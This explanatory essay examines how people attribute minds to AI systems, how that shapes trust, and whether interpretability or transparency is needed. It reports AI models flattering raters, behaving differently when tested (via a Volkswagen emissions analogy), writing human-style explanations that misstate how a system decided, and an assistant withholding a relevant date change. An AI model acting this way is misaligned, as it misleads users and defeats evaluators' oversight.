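People often talk about machines as if they had minds. A driver may say that the satnav thinks they are still on the old road, but this may be only a convenient way of speaking. Páez argues in *Robot Mindreading and the Problem of Trust* that the usual ways of testing whether people mean such talk literally are weak. Many studies ask people what a robot believes or wants. The question may lead someone who had never thought of the robot as wanting anything to come up with an answer on the spot.

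Brain imaging avoids the leading question, but researchers have to assume that activity in the regions people use to understand each other reflects reasoning about minds and not some other kind of thinking. The results are also mixed. Páez cites a study in which more human-like machines produced more activity in these regions, and another in which people's brains reacted differently to rock-paper-scissors depending on whether they thought their opponent was a person or a machine. Both could be right, since people might treat a human-like robot more like a person than they treat a plain one, but still not as a person.

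Páez's evidence goes up to 2019, before the current language models. In a more recent experiment, described in NYU's *Why Faster AI Isn't Always Better*, people did writing and advice tasks with a chatbot that took between two and twenty seconds to answer. Many interpreted a long pause as a sign that the system was thinking, but they sent as many messages and used the chatbot in much the same way regardless of the wait. This fits the view that people sometimes talk about a machine's mind without changing their behavior much.

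A better test is hard to design because people can make the same prediction for different reasons. Suppose a porter moves a dressing kit without scanning it, and the nurse expects the robot to look in the old cabinet. She may be attributing a false belief to the robot, or she may just know that it goes to the location in its stock list. We can tell these apart only if she also expects something the stock list wouldn't explain, such as the robot being embarrassed and taking more care next time.

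Whether mind attribution leads to trust is also uncertain. Páez cites a 2011 meta-analysis in which a robot's performance had the largest influence on how much people trusted it. People's attitudes to robots seemed to matter little, but few studies had examined those attitudes. He adds that people's feeling that they understand a machine can disappear as soon as it does something unexpected. He also worries that robots designed to seem as if they have minds may be harder to understand as machines.

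### Taking the AI's perspective

A person can consider what a system knows without deciding whether it has a mind. People who are good at this seem to get more out of AI. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) analysed data from 667 people who answered questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model. According to Northeastern University's *Want to get better at using AI?*, people got about 56% right alone, compared with 71% for GPT-4o and 39% for Llama. Working with GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points and working with Llama by 23, so people and Llama did much better together than either did alone.

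Riedl and Weidmann wanted to know whether working well with AI is a separate ability from answering questions well. Raw scores can't show this, because a person may get harder questions in one part of the test than in the other. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the people at the same time. In its simplest form:

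P(correct answer) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(difficulty − ability))

Riedl and Weidmann estimated two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with AI. They found that the two were distinct, although people who were good at the questions alone still did best overall. In their model, someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. Suppose Ana and Ben both have an ability of 0 alone, but with AI hers is 2 and his is 1. On a question of difficulty 0, each has a 50% chance alone, but with AI she has an 88% chance and he has a 73% chance. If there were only one ability, people who did equally well alone would also do equally well with AI.

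People who were better at working out and adapting to others' perspectives did better when working with AI, but not when working alone. The messages people sent to the AI suggest why. Some wrote "Help me answer this question" without including the question, which the model could not see. Others told the model they were bad at maths and asked for an explanation suitable for a twelve-year-old. The quality of the AI's replies also varied with how well a person was taking its perspective at that moment.

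Riedl thinks that perspective-taking leads people to write better messages, which lead to better replies. This is plausible because these people didn't do better alone, as they should have if they were simply cleverer or tried harder. But they may have had more practice with chatbots, which would teach anyone to include the question. Practice can't explain why the replies a person gets vary in quality during a session, but that could have another cause, such as people writing clearer messages about questions they already half understand. A correlation can't separate these explanations, but researchers could test Riedl's by asking a random half of participants to consider what the AI can see before writing each message.

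Even if perspective-taking causes the improvement, attributing a mind to the system may play no part in it. To include the question, a person only has to know what information the system receives, as she would with a search engine.

### Reading speed as confidence

When a colleague answers immediately, people usually assume that she is sure. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming (2026) tested whether people make the same assumption about machines. In the first of seven experiments, 113 people watched an agent choose which of two grainy images contained a faint striped pattern, then rated how confident the agent seemed from 0 to 100. The researchers described the agent as another person in half the trials and as a robot in the other half, but generated the behaviour of both in the same way, from the choices of earlier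 participants.

People rated faster choices as more confident, and speed affected their ratings of the robot slightly more than their ratings of the person. They also rated the robot as more confident overall than the person, although it was no faster or more accurate. This also happened in most of the other experiments in which people rated an AI and a person.

| What people watched | Average confidence rating for the AI | For the person |
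|---|---|---|
| Finding a pattern, with human-like timing | 54 | 46 |
| Finding a pattern, with fast, regular timing | 64 | 52 |
| The same, with the AI called a "computer algorithm" and no picture of it | 57 | 48 |
| Judging which country has more people | 63 | 59 |
| Naming the emotion on a face | 70 | 70 |

The gap disappeared for emotions, perhaps because people don't expect machines to be good at them. Another experiment supports this explanation. People first watched one algorithm get 79% of its choices right and another get 54% right. When both then got 65% right, people still rated the first as more confident.

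These impressions can affect what people do. In another experiment, 52 people made their own choices and then received advice. When the advice differed from their choice, they changed their minds more often if it came from an algorithm than from a person, although both advisers were equally accurate.

Speed is a poor guide to an AI system's confidence, because it also depends on the size of the system, the length of its answer and how busy its computers are. The agents in these experiments were not chatbots, and a fast chatbot doesn't necessarily make a better impression. In the NYU experiment, people rated answers that took two seconds as less thoughtful and less useful than slower ones. People may think that someone who answers immediately is confident but hasn't thought very hard. Whether they are judging confidence or thoughtfulness, they are relying on a delay that a developer can change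 without changing the answer.

### Expecting even ability

It is sensible to assume that a person who can do a hard task can also do an easy one, since someone who can solve differential equations can almost certainly add up a bill. The same assumption often fails for AI systems. In Yadav and colleagues' conversations, for example, GPT-5 was very good at identifying a speaker's state of mind but did worse than guessing at choosing what the speaker said next, a gap that few counsellors would show.

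Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, found that people expect AI agents to perform better than other people on average, and more consistently across types of problem. The study compared types of problem rather than levels of difficulty, so it is only indirect evidence that people expect a system that succeeds at hard tasks to succeed at easy ones. But anyone who expects a system to be about equally good at everything will be too quick to rely on it for a new task after seeing it do something impressive.

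### Missing what an update has changed

A person's accurate mental model of an AI system can become inaccurate when the developer updates the system. *Updates in human-AI teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) examines this problem. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites that paper as evidence that a more capable AI can hurt a team's performance.

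The nurse who takes advice on dressings shows how this can happen. If she followed the AI only in routine cases, which made up 70% of the total, and relied on her own judgment in the rest, where she was 75% accurate, she was right 89% of the time. Suppose an update lowers the AI's accuracy in routine cases from 95% to 88% but raises it in unusual ones from 50% to 95%. The AI's overall accuracy rises from 81.5% to 90.1%, but if the nurse keeps to her old rule, the team's accuracy falls from 89% to 84.1% (0.7 × 88% + 0.3 × 75%).

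She would do better to follow the new version every time. But she has learned to ignore the system's advice in unusual cases, so she may take a long time to notice that it has improved on them.

Bansal and colleagues describe a trade-off between an update's performance and its compatibility, or how well it fits what users have learned to expect. A different update might keep the AI at 95% accuracy in routine cases and raise it only to 60% in unusual ones. Its overall accuracy would be 84.5%, well below the other update's, but the nurse would still be right 89% of the time without changing anything. The more accurate update is better for the team only if someone tells her what has changed.

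### Counting agreement twice

People can also misjudge how much an AI system's agreement is worth. Suppose a nurse is deciding whether a wound is infected. A photograph favours infection by three to one, but the patient's normal temperature counts against it by four to one. Together, these give odds of three to four, so the wound is probably not infected. The AI has seen only the photograph, and it reports odds of three to one in favour. The nurse has already counted the photograph, so this report adds no new evidence. If she treats it as independent and multiplies her odds by three, she gets nine to four and wrongly concludes that the wound is probably infected.

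This mistake is called correlation neglect, and Kong and colleagues, most of them at MIT, worked out when it makes a team less accurate than a person alone. In their model, λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has, and β is the weight she gives to the AI. They call β trust, though it is closer to reliance because it describes how she uses the advice. If she ignores the overlap completely, the AI makes her less accurate whenever:

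AI's capability < person's capability × (β + 2λ − 2) ÷ β

Capability here means how informative the person's or the AI's evidence is. If the person gives the AI full weight (β = 1) and 90% of its evidence overlaps with hers, an AI with less than 80% of her capability will make her perform worse. If she gives it half that weight, the threshold falls to 60%. Trusting the AI too little therefore partly protects a person who neglects the overlap. With full weight and an overlap of 50% or less, the AI can't make her perform worse.

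The harm in this model can be small. If someone is right 76% of the time alone, gives the AI full weight and has a 90% overlap with it, the model's accuracy formula implies that even the most harmful AI would lower her accuracy by only about one percentage point.

Kong and colleagues then applied the model to *ChatBench*, a dataset of people answering questions with GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. In the part they used, people gave an answer and stated their confidence, then saw the AI's response and could change their answer. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. The estimated overlap was only about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, far too low for double-counting to do much harm. The data also ruled out that people ignored the overlap completely, but weren't enough to determine how much of it they noticed.

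People's main mistake was giving the AI only about a quarter of the weight they should have. When they disagreed with GPT-4o, they switched to its answer 70% of the time. A simulated rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right switched 92% of the time and was 2.6 points more accurate than people were. With Llama, the same kind of rule did 1.4 points worse than people. Kong and colleagues suggest this is because people could read Llama's answers and judge its reasoning, which the rule could not.

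*A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, an MIT press release published on WebWire in November 2026, gives the example of a radiologist who takes the AI's agreement as confirmation of a wrong diagnosis. The mathematics describes this danger, which may be greater in radiology, where the doctor and the AI look at the same X-ray. But the experiment used exam questions and mostly found participants relying too little on good advice. Riedl and Weidmann's participants also worked with the same two AI models on the same subjects, so the two studies shouldn't count as independent evidence that AI help works this well.

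People sometimes rely heavily on AI suggestions. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a question-answering study, only 7.7% of teams' final answers differed from both answers the AI systems had suggested. This reliance was mostly sensible, since people alone were right little more than a third of the time and the teams were right 81.7% of the time. But some teams gave up a correct answer for a wrong suggestion.

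### Human-like design and the word "teammate"

A name, a face or a friendly manner can make people trust a system more without making it any more dependable. In *Human or Machine?*, Bailey (2025) had people work with AI teammates that differed in how human they seemed and how reliable they were. Human-like design and emojis could each increase trust, but both effects depended on how reliable the AI was. Bailey warns that people may trust an unreliable system too much if it seems human. Trust could also rise when an AI adapted its behaviour to people's social expectations, but it fell by more when the AI got those expectations wrong, and performance fell too.

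The same increase in trust can do much more damage when a system is unreliable. Suppose a friendly voice leads the nurse to check 30% of the robot's deliveries instead of 50%. If 2 deliveries in 100 are wrong, she misses 1.4 mistakes on average instead of 1. If 20 in 100 are wrong, she misses 14 instead of 10. A friendly voice can therefore do more harm if designers add it before they make the robot reliable.

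Calling the system a teammate could have a similar effect, since labels alone can change what people think of a system. In the "computer algorithm" experiment, Colombatto and Fleming showed people identical behaviour under two labels, and the ratings differed by nine points. To test the "teammate" label, researchers would need to give everyone the same AI, call it a teammate for half of them and a tool for the rest, and measure what mental states people attribute to it and how readily they accept its help.

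*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies of how people assign blame, with about 1,800 participants in total. Participants imagined that a two-member team at a bank had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. It was unclear which member was at fault. People assigned 7 to 14 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, to a human whose partner was an AI than to one whose partner was another human. They did so even when they imagined being that human themselves.

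Nyilasy and colleagues found that people blamed the human more because they thought the AI had less freedom to decide. How much of a mind they attributed to the AI did not explain the effect. Both kinds of team were described as teams, so the studies can't isolate the effect of that label, and people may react differently to a real mistake than to an imagined one at a bank. But the studies suggest that people can accept an AI as a team member without holding it responsible the way they would a human colleague.

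### When it helps to treat a system as a believer

The intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behavior by attributing beliefs and desires to it, often works well for the ward robot. If the nurse assumes that the robot believes its stock list and wants to deliver what she asked for, she can predict where it will go, even when the list is wrong. She can also correct the robot by giving it new information. The stance works because the robot's stock list functions as a belief.

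Chatbots are harder to predict by treating them like people, because what a chatbot writes about someone's belief may not guide what it does. In one example, Ana's dinner has been moved to another day, and her assistant has information showing that she has the wrong date. Someone who thought of the assistant as a friend would expect it to warn her, but it books her taxi without mentioning the change.

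A chatbot's remarks about itself can be equally misleading. When a user accuses a chatbot of doing something underhand, it often apologises, and people share the apology as a confession. Mishra (2026), in *Honest Non-Signals*, points out that an apology is the kind of text that tends to follow an accusation, so it is very weak evidence of what happened earlier in the conversation. A user can check this by accusing the chatbot of something it plainly didn't do. If it apologises for that too, the user has little reason to take its other confessions seriously.

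Attributing a goal can also lead someone to try the wrong remedy. Suppose the robot stops in front of a newly polished floor because reflections interfere with its laser scanner. The nurse may think it is waiting for permission to cross and tell it to go ahead, but it doesn't move. To solve the problem, she has to know something about how the robot works, because no belief or desire that she would attribute to a colleague explains why it stopped.

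## The argument that people need interpretability and transparency to model AI

The nurse misread the robot at the polished floor because she didn't know how its laser scanner works. Many people conclude from cases like this that nobody can sensibly trust an AI partner until it is interpretable and transparent. Writers often use these two words interchangeably, which makes the conclusion hard to assess.

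### Interpretability, transparency and explanation

Interpretability is how well a person can understand how a system turns inputs into outputs. Transparency is the availability of information about a system, including its state, its plans, and how people built, tested and govern it. An explanation is an account, given to a particular person, of how a system works or why it did something. Mittelstadt's *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes the terms similarly but limits transparency to information about the people and institutions behind a system.

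A system that advises the nurse on dressings could have any one of these without the others. Suppose it is a large neural network, and its maker publishes the training photographs, the code, the test results and the name of the person who is responsible for its mistakes. The system is transparent, but it isn't interpretable, because not even its engineers can follow how millions of numbers turn a photograph into the words "foam dressing". If the system is instead four printed rules, beginning with "if the wound is wet, use foam", it is interpretable because the nurse can follow every step, but it isn't transparent if nobody will tell her who wrote the rules, whether anyone tested them or whether a foam manufacturer paid for them.

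She could also get an explanation from a system that is neither interpretable nor transparent. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, describes a common method called LIME, in which a second program changes parts of an input, records how the system's output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. For a system that diagnoses illnesses, LIME might produce "sneeze, headache, no fatigue, so flu". The simple model imitates the system on similar cases, but the system never used it. The explanation can therefore be clear and convincing but wrong about how the system reached its diagnosis.

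Mittelstadt notes that some researchers instead call a model interpretable if a well-informed person can consistently predict what it will do. Under that definition, it is trivially true that people need interpretability to predict AI systems. The claim is only worth arguing about if interpretability means understanding how a system works, since people may be able to predict a system without understanding it.

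### The four premises

The argument for requiring both interpretability and transparency has four premises:

1. Partners must be able to anticipate each other.
2. People do this by attributing beliefs and goals, which works because they share a kind of mind and social norms.
3. AI systems reach decisions differently, so the same attributions misfire.
4. Interpretability and transparency supply what is missing.

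The conclusion is that well-placed trust in an AI partner requires them.

Mark Bailey of the National Intelligence University in the United States defends the second and third premises in *Why humans can't trust AI* (The Conversation, 2023). He argues that people can largely predict each other because they share human experience, and that they expect each other to behave as they should and care how others see them. He imagines a passenger in a self-driving car when a child runs into the road. A human driver could explain afterwards what she did and why, and most drivers would instinctively avoid the child. The car might calculate that hitting the child is the best option, and the passenger can't find out why by inspecting trillions of parameters.

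Even if all four premises are true, they show only that interpretability and transparency would help. Something else might help just as much, so the conclusion that trust requires them follows only with the added premise that nothing else would work.

The premise that partners must anticipate each other is true, but each partner only needs to anticipate the behaviour that their own work depends on. Teams can avoid a lot of guesswork with fixed roles and plain requests, though even a nurse who leaves all the restocking to a robot has to expect that it will restock. She can plan her morning without knowing which corridor the robot will take or how it chooses one, while the engineer who maintains it may need to know both.

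### People are opaque too

People predict each other without seeing how anyone's brain reaches a decision, and the reasons people give for their own decisions are often wrong. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) use this to argue that critics hold AI systems to a double standard. They cite a researcher's remark that loan officers decide largely on the first few seconds and on how much they like the applicant. A judge may settle on a fair outcome first and then search the precedents for a justification.

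Peters describes an experiment by Johansson and colleagues in which people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most didn't notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

Zerilli and colleagues conclude that explanations of AI decisions should resemble the reasons people give each other. If someone asks why Mary stayed in on Saturday, a good answer is that she is saving for a house, and a description of her neurons would be useless. Similarly, an insurer's system could tell a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if she had done 10% or less of her driving at night. Zerilli and colleagues criticise a House of Lords committee that, in a 2018 report, opposed using any AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it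 could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. They think the standard should depend on what is at stake, whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

According to Young (2022), the psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that people ask more of algorithms than of humans because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

This is a good objection to demanding a full account of every AI decision, but it doesn't refute the premise that people anticipate each other by attributing beliefs and goals. Zerilli and colleagues rely on that premise. They think such attributions are good enough for people and should therefore be good enough for machines, an inference their critics dispute.

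In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill points out that the hidden processes behind human decisions are much the same in everyone and have changed little over a long time, while AI systems learn from very different data, have different goals and change quickly. He imagines new kinds of humans who vary as much as AI systems, evolve as fast and might be as indifferent to other people's concerns. He argues that it would be foolish to let them make important decisions just because they could give reasons as well as anyone else.

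Hill also calls people's hidden processes safe. That is too generous, since people have done terrible things for reasons they misdescribed to themselves. But his point about variety is strong. A nurse with twenty years' experience can guess a lot about a new colleague on the first morning, but what she has learned about the robot may no longer be true after a software update.

Peters argues that giving a reason can also make a person more predictable, even if the reason is invented. Suppose a nurse moves a kit on a whim and, when a colleague asks why, says that heavy things belong on low shelves. She will then probably try to keep heavy things on low shelves, and her colleagues can plan around that. LIME's explanations don't affect the behavior of the system they describe in this way. Chatbots are a less clear case, because a reason a chatbot gives stays in the conversation and can influence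 what it writes next. But the effect ends with the conversation unless the chatbot keeps a memory between conversations.

Sometimes an explanation in terms of beliefs is correct but doesn't help anyone fix the problem. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, give the example of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed and killed 189 people. An automatic system that adjusted the aircraft's angle relied heavily on one sensor, which malfunctioned. One could say the system believed the nose was too high and decided to push it down. But to prevent another crash, engineers had to know that a single faulty sensor could produce this "belief". Günther and Kasirzadeh add that because people can inspect and redesign an algorithm far more easily than a brain, people are more responsible for what an algorithm does.

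The crash shows that someone has to understand the design of such a system, but not that everyone who depends on it has to. Passengers could reasonably rely on engineers and regulators to check the sensors. The argument for interpretability is much more plausible without the requirement that everyone who works with an AI system understand it.

### When attributions misfire

Günther and Kasirzadeh also describe a system for which attributing beliefs doesn't work at all. It decides whether a picture contains a dog from 1,200 numbers, *x*₁ to *x*₁₂₀₀, which represent the colours of the pixels. It combines these into features that it uses to make the decision, and one of them might be:

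*x*₁⁷ × (1 ÷ *x*₂³) × *x*₄ × ∛*x*₅

No ordinary belief about dogs corresponds to this quantity. Someone who says the system thinks dogs have four legs can't predict which pictures it gets wrong. A program that approximates the feature in words doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can check whether the words match what the feature represents.

However, they accept that attributing beliefs and intentions works for some other systems, including conventional chess computers. Such a program may search millions of positions, which no person does, yet an opponent who assumes that it wants to protect its queen will predict many of its moves. So these attributions can work even when a system reaches its decisions differently from a person. They fail only if they lead to bad predictions, and this has to be checked separately for each kind of system.

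Language models are probably easier for people to understand than the dog classifier, because they learn from an enormous amount of text in which people describe what they think, want and do. Someone who asks a chatbot to help write a eulogy can expect a respectful tone without asking for one. Bailey claims in The Conversation that AI doesn't adjust its behaviour to how others perceive it. That claim is hard to defend for models trained on people's ratings, because they can learn to flatter. People may also be able to judge a model's answers by reading its reasoning, as Kong and colleagues suggested.

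But a model can write like a person without deciding like one, as Ana's assistant did when it booked her taxi, and then its mistakes are harder to anticipate. The dog classifier doesn't seem to think about dogs as people do, so it doesn't create this problem. Someone may successfully attribute beliefs to a chatbot a hundred times and have no warning that the next attribution will fail. The third premise is therefore too sweeping, but it is true of some systems and of some of what chatbots do.

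### Running the system instead of looking inside

People may be able to learn what they need to know by trying a system out. In *Trust in AI*, Shen (2022) argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while being able to run the system at will is both. He also describes a ladder of model access.

| Level | What a person can do | What she can find out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because she doesn't know the model exists | Nothing |
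| 1 | Run it in a limited way | What its inputs and outputs look like |
| 2 | Run it at will, without seeing inside | How well it does on any task and any data |
| 3 | Run it at will and understand its insides | What it has learned and how it decides |

Shen regards an AI system as a tool, so he thinks trusting it comes down to predicting whether it will do a specified job. He calls the specification a contract. It states which cases the system will face, what it has to do with them and what counts as success. The person then has to estimate:

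P(the system fulfils the contract | evidence about its behaviour)

If someone can run the system on whatever cases she likes, she can collect the evidence for this estimate at level 2, so she doesn't need level 3. Doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. People with a new pacemaker check their pulse at first but gradually come to trust the device.

Shen argues that understanding a system's internal workings is often not enough. Programmers test complicated software even when they can read every line of it. The computer scientist Donald Knuth once warned users of some code that he had only proved it correct, not tried it.

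Shen's claim that running the system is enough follows almost directly from his definitions. He accepts that collecting the evidence can take enormous effort. Suppose the ward robot completes 1,000 randomly chosen test deliveries without a mistake. If its true failure rate were 0.3%, it would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect record, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. So the hospital can't confidently rule out a failure rate of that size, which would mean about one mistake a week on a ward with 50 deliveries a day. To rule out a rate of one in 100,000 with the same confidence, it would need about 300,000 perfect deliveries.

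Tests also tell people only about situations similar to the ones tested. Shen mentions early medical models whose developers tested them on one hospital's data and wrongly concluded that they would work at another. He also describes an image classifier that used spoons to recognise pictures of chocolate sauce. If every test picture of sauce includes a spoon, the classifier could pass a million tests without anyone discovering this. Someone who can see which parts of a picture it uses can predict, without collecting new pictures, that it will fail on sauce with no spoon.

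A careful tester could take away the spoon, but only if she thought to do so. Shen agrees that interpretability is especially good at revealing where a model will fail. He adds that it can help people with a concern they can't yet define precisely, such as a suspicion that a system is unfair.

A system may also behave differently when people test it. Shen treats AI systems as deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, but even a deterministic system can respond to differences between a test and ordinary use. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official laboratory test and fully controlled emissions only during it. Repeating that test would not have shown inspectors how much the cars polluted on the road.

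Researchers exposed those cars by measuring their emissions during ordinary driving, which was still an external test. So this example supports more realistic tests as much as it supports looking inside the system. But realistic tests are harder to design for a language model, because it can use anything in the text it receives to distinguish a test from a real request. If testers can't make the two look alike, they need other evidence about what the system will do, and its internal workings are an obvious place to look.

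Most people who depend on an AI system can't run it at will. The nurse can't try out the dressing adviser on thousands of wounds, so she depends on someone else's tests and needs to know who did them, which kinds of wound they included and how often the system was wrong. This is part of transparency as defined here. Shen groups transparency with interpretability because he uses both words for seeing inside a model. If the two are separated, his argument counts against requiring interpretability but for requiring transparency. He wants developers to publish evidence about how their models behave, in plain language as well as technical terms.

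Shen also thinks that transparency about engineering practices is crucial when someone else operates the system. Two countries may each trust that the other's nuclear weapons work as advertised without trusting how the other would use them. Similarly, the nurse may have excellent evidence that the dressing adviser does what its owner wants but still need to know whether the owner sells dressings.

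### A machine that is easy to read as a mind

Designers could try to make AI systems easier to predict by making them seem more like people. Páez argues that this can conflict with making them understandable as machines. He discusses AI rationalization, in which a system explains its action the way a person might have explained doing the same thing. The method's designers don't intend the explanation to describe how the system actually decided, so Páez remarks that the method, in a sense, creates "lying robots". The designers accept the loss of accuracy because such explanations are quick and easy for non-experts to follow.

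The conflict also runs the other way. A screen that shows a robot's internal states and decision steps in real time can help someone understand how it works, but Páez thinks that seeing this machinery makes it harder to think of the robot as having beliefs and desires like a person's. Designers may therefore have to trade off subjective trust, which comes from the feeling of closeness that human-like features encourage, against objective trust, which comes from knowing that the system's decisions are justified.

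Páez thinks the right balance depends on what people use the robot for and how much harm it could do. Someone who keeps a companion robot for comfort may not want to know how it chooses its words, and knowing might spoil the comfort. That person's doctors do need to know, because they have to make sure the robot isn't harming their patient's mental health. A friendly account of the robot's feelings doesn't help a developer who is trying to fix it. In law, finance and medicine, he argues, people will reasonably demand that the stated reasons match the real process.

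His argument is theoretical, and he accepts that a robot might be both transparent and engaging. The ward robot is a possible example. If the nurse asks why it went to cabinet B, it could answer "I thought the kit was there". This is easy to understand and also true of its design, because the robot acts on its stock list as a person acts on a belief. "I wanted to save you a walk" would be just as easy to understand, but false if its program contains nothing about saving her walks. For the dog classifier, there may be no explanation that is both familiar and true. The trade-off is therefore most severe for systems whose internal workings don't resemble beliefs or goals.

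### Necessary, sometimes necessary or only useful

In its strongest form, the argument is that well-placed trust in an AI partner requires both interpretability and transparency. This is false for interpretability, because people have well-placed trust in electrocardiogram machines and pacemakers without understanding how they work. Mittelstadt also points out that how a system reaches its decisions may not matter when its mistakes have little or no impact.

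In its weakest form, the argument is only that interpretability and transparency are useful. They often are, but they can also do harm, for example if people trust a model more than its performance justifies because they can understand it. The claim also has few practical consequences, since a hospital could accept it and still buy a system that nobody understands.

The moderate reading is that people need interpretability and transparency when the stakes are high or the situation is new. But people need interpretability only when both are true. The stakes are high with a pacemaker, but it does a narrow job that its makers can test very thoroughly. When a robot suggests a shelf for a new brand of gloves, the situation is new, but the stakes are low and the nurse can just try the shelf.

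| | Tests cover the situations well | New situations keep arising |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes cost little | Counting gloves: a short trial is enough | Suggesting a shelf for new gloves: try it and see |
| Mistakes cost a lot | Pacemaker: a long record of tests is enough | Advice on rare wounds: tests leave a gap that interpretability could help fill |

The moderate reading still holds with this change, as long as it doesn't require the nurse to understand the system herself. Engineers or regulators could examine how the dressing adviser handles rare wounds and tell her when to ignore it. Whether current methods let them do this reliably is a separate question.

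Transparency is necessary more often than interpretability. A heart patient can trust her pacemaker without learning how it works, but someone needs to have tested it and reported the results honestly. Even if she doesn't read the results herself, she relies on her doctor's trust in the device, which depends on them.

People may also be entitled to an explanation for reasons unrelated to predicting what a system will do. Shen notes that lenders in the United States must identify the main factors behind a credit score when they refuse someone credit. An applicant who is told these factors can challenge the refusal or improve her chances next time, even if she never deals with that lender again.

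If nobody can interpret a system whose mistakes would be harmful in new situations, it may be sensible to trust it with less. In his essay for The Conversation, Bailey describes how the US Department of Defense keeps a person either "in the loop", where the system recommends an action and a person has to start it, or "on the loop", where the system can act but a person can stop it. He doubts this will work for long, because systems that act on each other's decisions may soon leave people too little time to step in. On the ward there is usually enough time, so when the adviser suggests a dressing for a rare wound, the nurse can ask a specialist before she uses it.

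## What helps people predict an AI system, and how well it works

To know when to ask a specialist, a nurse who gets advice on wound dressings from an AI system has to predict when the system might be wrong. Designers have tried to make AI systems easier to predict by changing how they move, what they display and what information they give about their decisions. Researchers usually evaluate these methods by measuring simulatability, which is how well a person can predict what a system will do on new inputs.

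### Testing people's predictions

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) measured simulatability in two ways. In forward simulation, a person studies examples of a system's outputs and then predicts its output for new cases. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees the system's output for one case and predicts what it would be if the case were slightly different. For example, if the adviser recommends foam for a wet wound, the nurse might have to predict what it would recommend if the wound were dry.

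Tests of whether explanations help people predict an AI system are easy to design badly. Many explanations include the system's answer, so people tested on the cases they just saw explained can repeat it. People can also score well by working out the correct answer themselves, since a good system usually gives that answer. Hase and Bansal therefore tested people on new or altered cases, and balanced the cases the system got right against those it got wrong. They also measured how well people predicted after seeing the same examples without explanations.

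The participants were 32 students who had taken a course in computing or statistics. They predicted the outputs of one system that judged whether film reviews were positive and another that judged whether people earned over $50,000 a year. Of five kinds of explanation, only two clearly helped. LIME, which imitates the system with a simpler model, raised the students' accuracy on the income data by about 11 percentage points, from an average of 71%. Showing them the known case that the system treated as most similar raised their accuracy on counterfactual questions by about ten points, from 63%. But these were two of 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one such result in that many.

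The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the system's behaviour, but their ratings did not predict which explanations helped them. A combination of several methods got some of the best ratings but did not clearly improve their predictions. A hospital that asks its nurses whether they like a system's explanations will therefore learn little about whether they can predict what the system will do.

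Tests with people are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models in place of people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can go wrong because language models can predict many of a system's answers without any information about it. Given only the task and the names of the categories, language models predicted more than 70% of the system's answers on several datasets. The system was right in half of the test cases, so always giving the correct answer would have scored only 50%. The language models must therefore have matched at least 40% of the system's mistakes, perhaps because the same cases are hard for both. Adding explanations changed their predictions very little.

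One remedy is to hide the category names, so that a language model sees only "Class 1" and "Class 2" and has to learn what they mean from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues then tried an "explanation" that revealed only the hidden name, such as "surgeon". It beat every real explanation method, although it contained nothing about how the system decides.

### Movement that shows where a robot is going

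A nurse working with a robot often only needs to predict which cabinet it is heading for. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan et al., 2013) distinguishes predictable motion, which matches what someone who already knows the robot's goal would expect, from legible motion, which lets someone who doesn't know the goal quickly work it out.

Dragan and colleagues assume that the observer uses inverse planning. In a simplified form:

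P(goal | path so far) ∝ exp(−β × detour) × P(goal)

The detour for a goal is how much longer the robot's whole trip would be than the shortest route to that goal. Suppose cabinets A and B stand four metres apart on the far wall, ten metres away, and the robot starts opposite the point midway between them. It is going to B, the nurse initially considers both equally likely, and β is 3 per metre. If the robot drives straight at B, then after three metres its detour for A is 32 centimetres, and the probability of B is 72%. If it first swings out towards B's side of the room, the probability after three metres is 91%, and the trip is only about 22 centimetres longer.

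The straight path is still more predictable. If the nurse has just sent the robot to B, she expects it to drive straight there, and the swing may make her wonder what it is avoiding. A designer therefore has to know whether she will already know where the robot is going. In a later experiment, published in 2015, Dragan and colleagues had people work with a robot on a shared task. Legible motion led to more fluent teamwork than predictable motion, and motion planned with neither in mind harmed coordination. This agrees with Yu and colleagues' grid game, in which the best agent chose movements that made its goal obvious.

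The nurse can tell from the robot's legible movement where it is going but not why, so the movement won't help her predict what the robot will do tomorrow in a different corridor.

### Correcting only what the person has wrong

Suppose a nurse expects a robot to take the direct corridor, which takes 40 seconds, but it goes round by the lifts, which takes 70. She is wrong about the robot in three ways. She doesn't know that reflections from the corridor's newly polished floor stop it, she thinks its battery lasts eight hours when it lasts six, and she thinks it can carry two trays when it can carry one. The robot could tell her all of this, but only the information about the floor would explain why it took the longer route.

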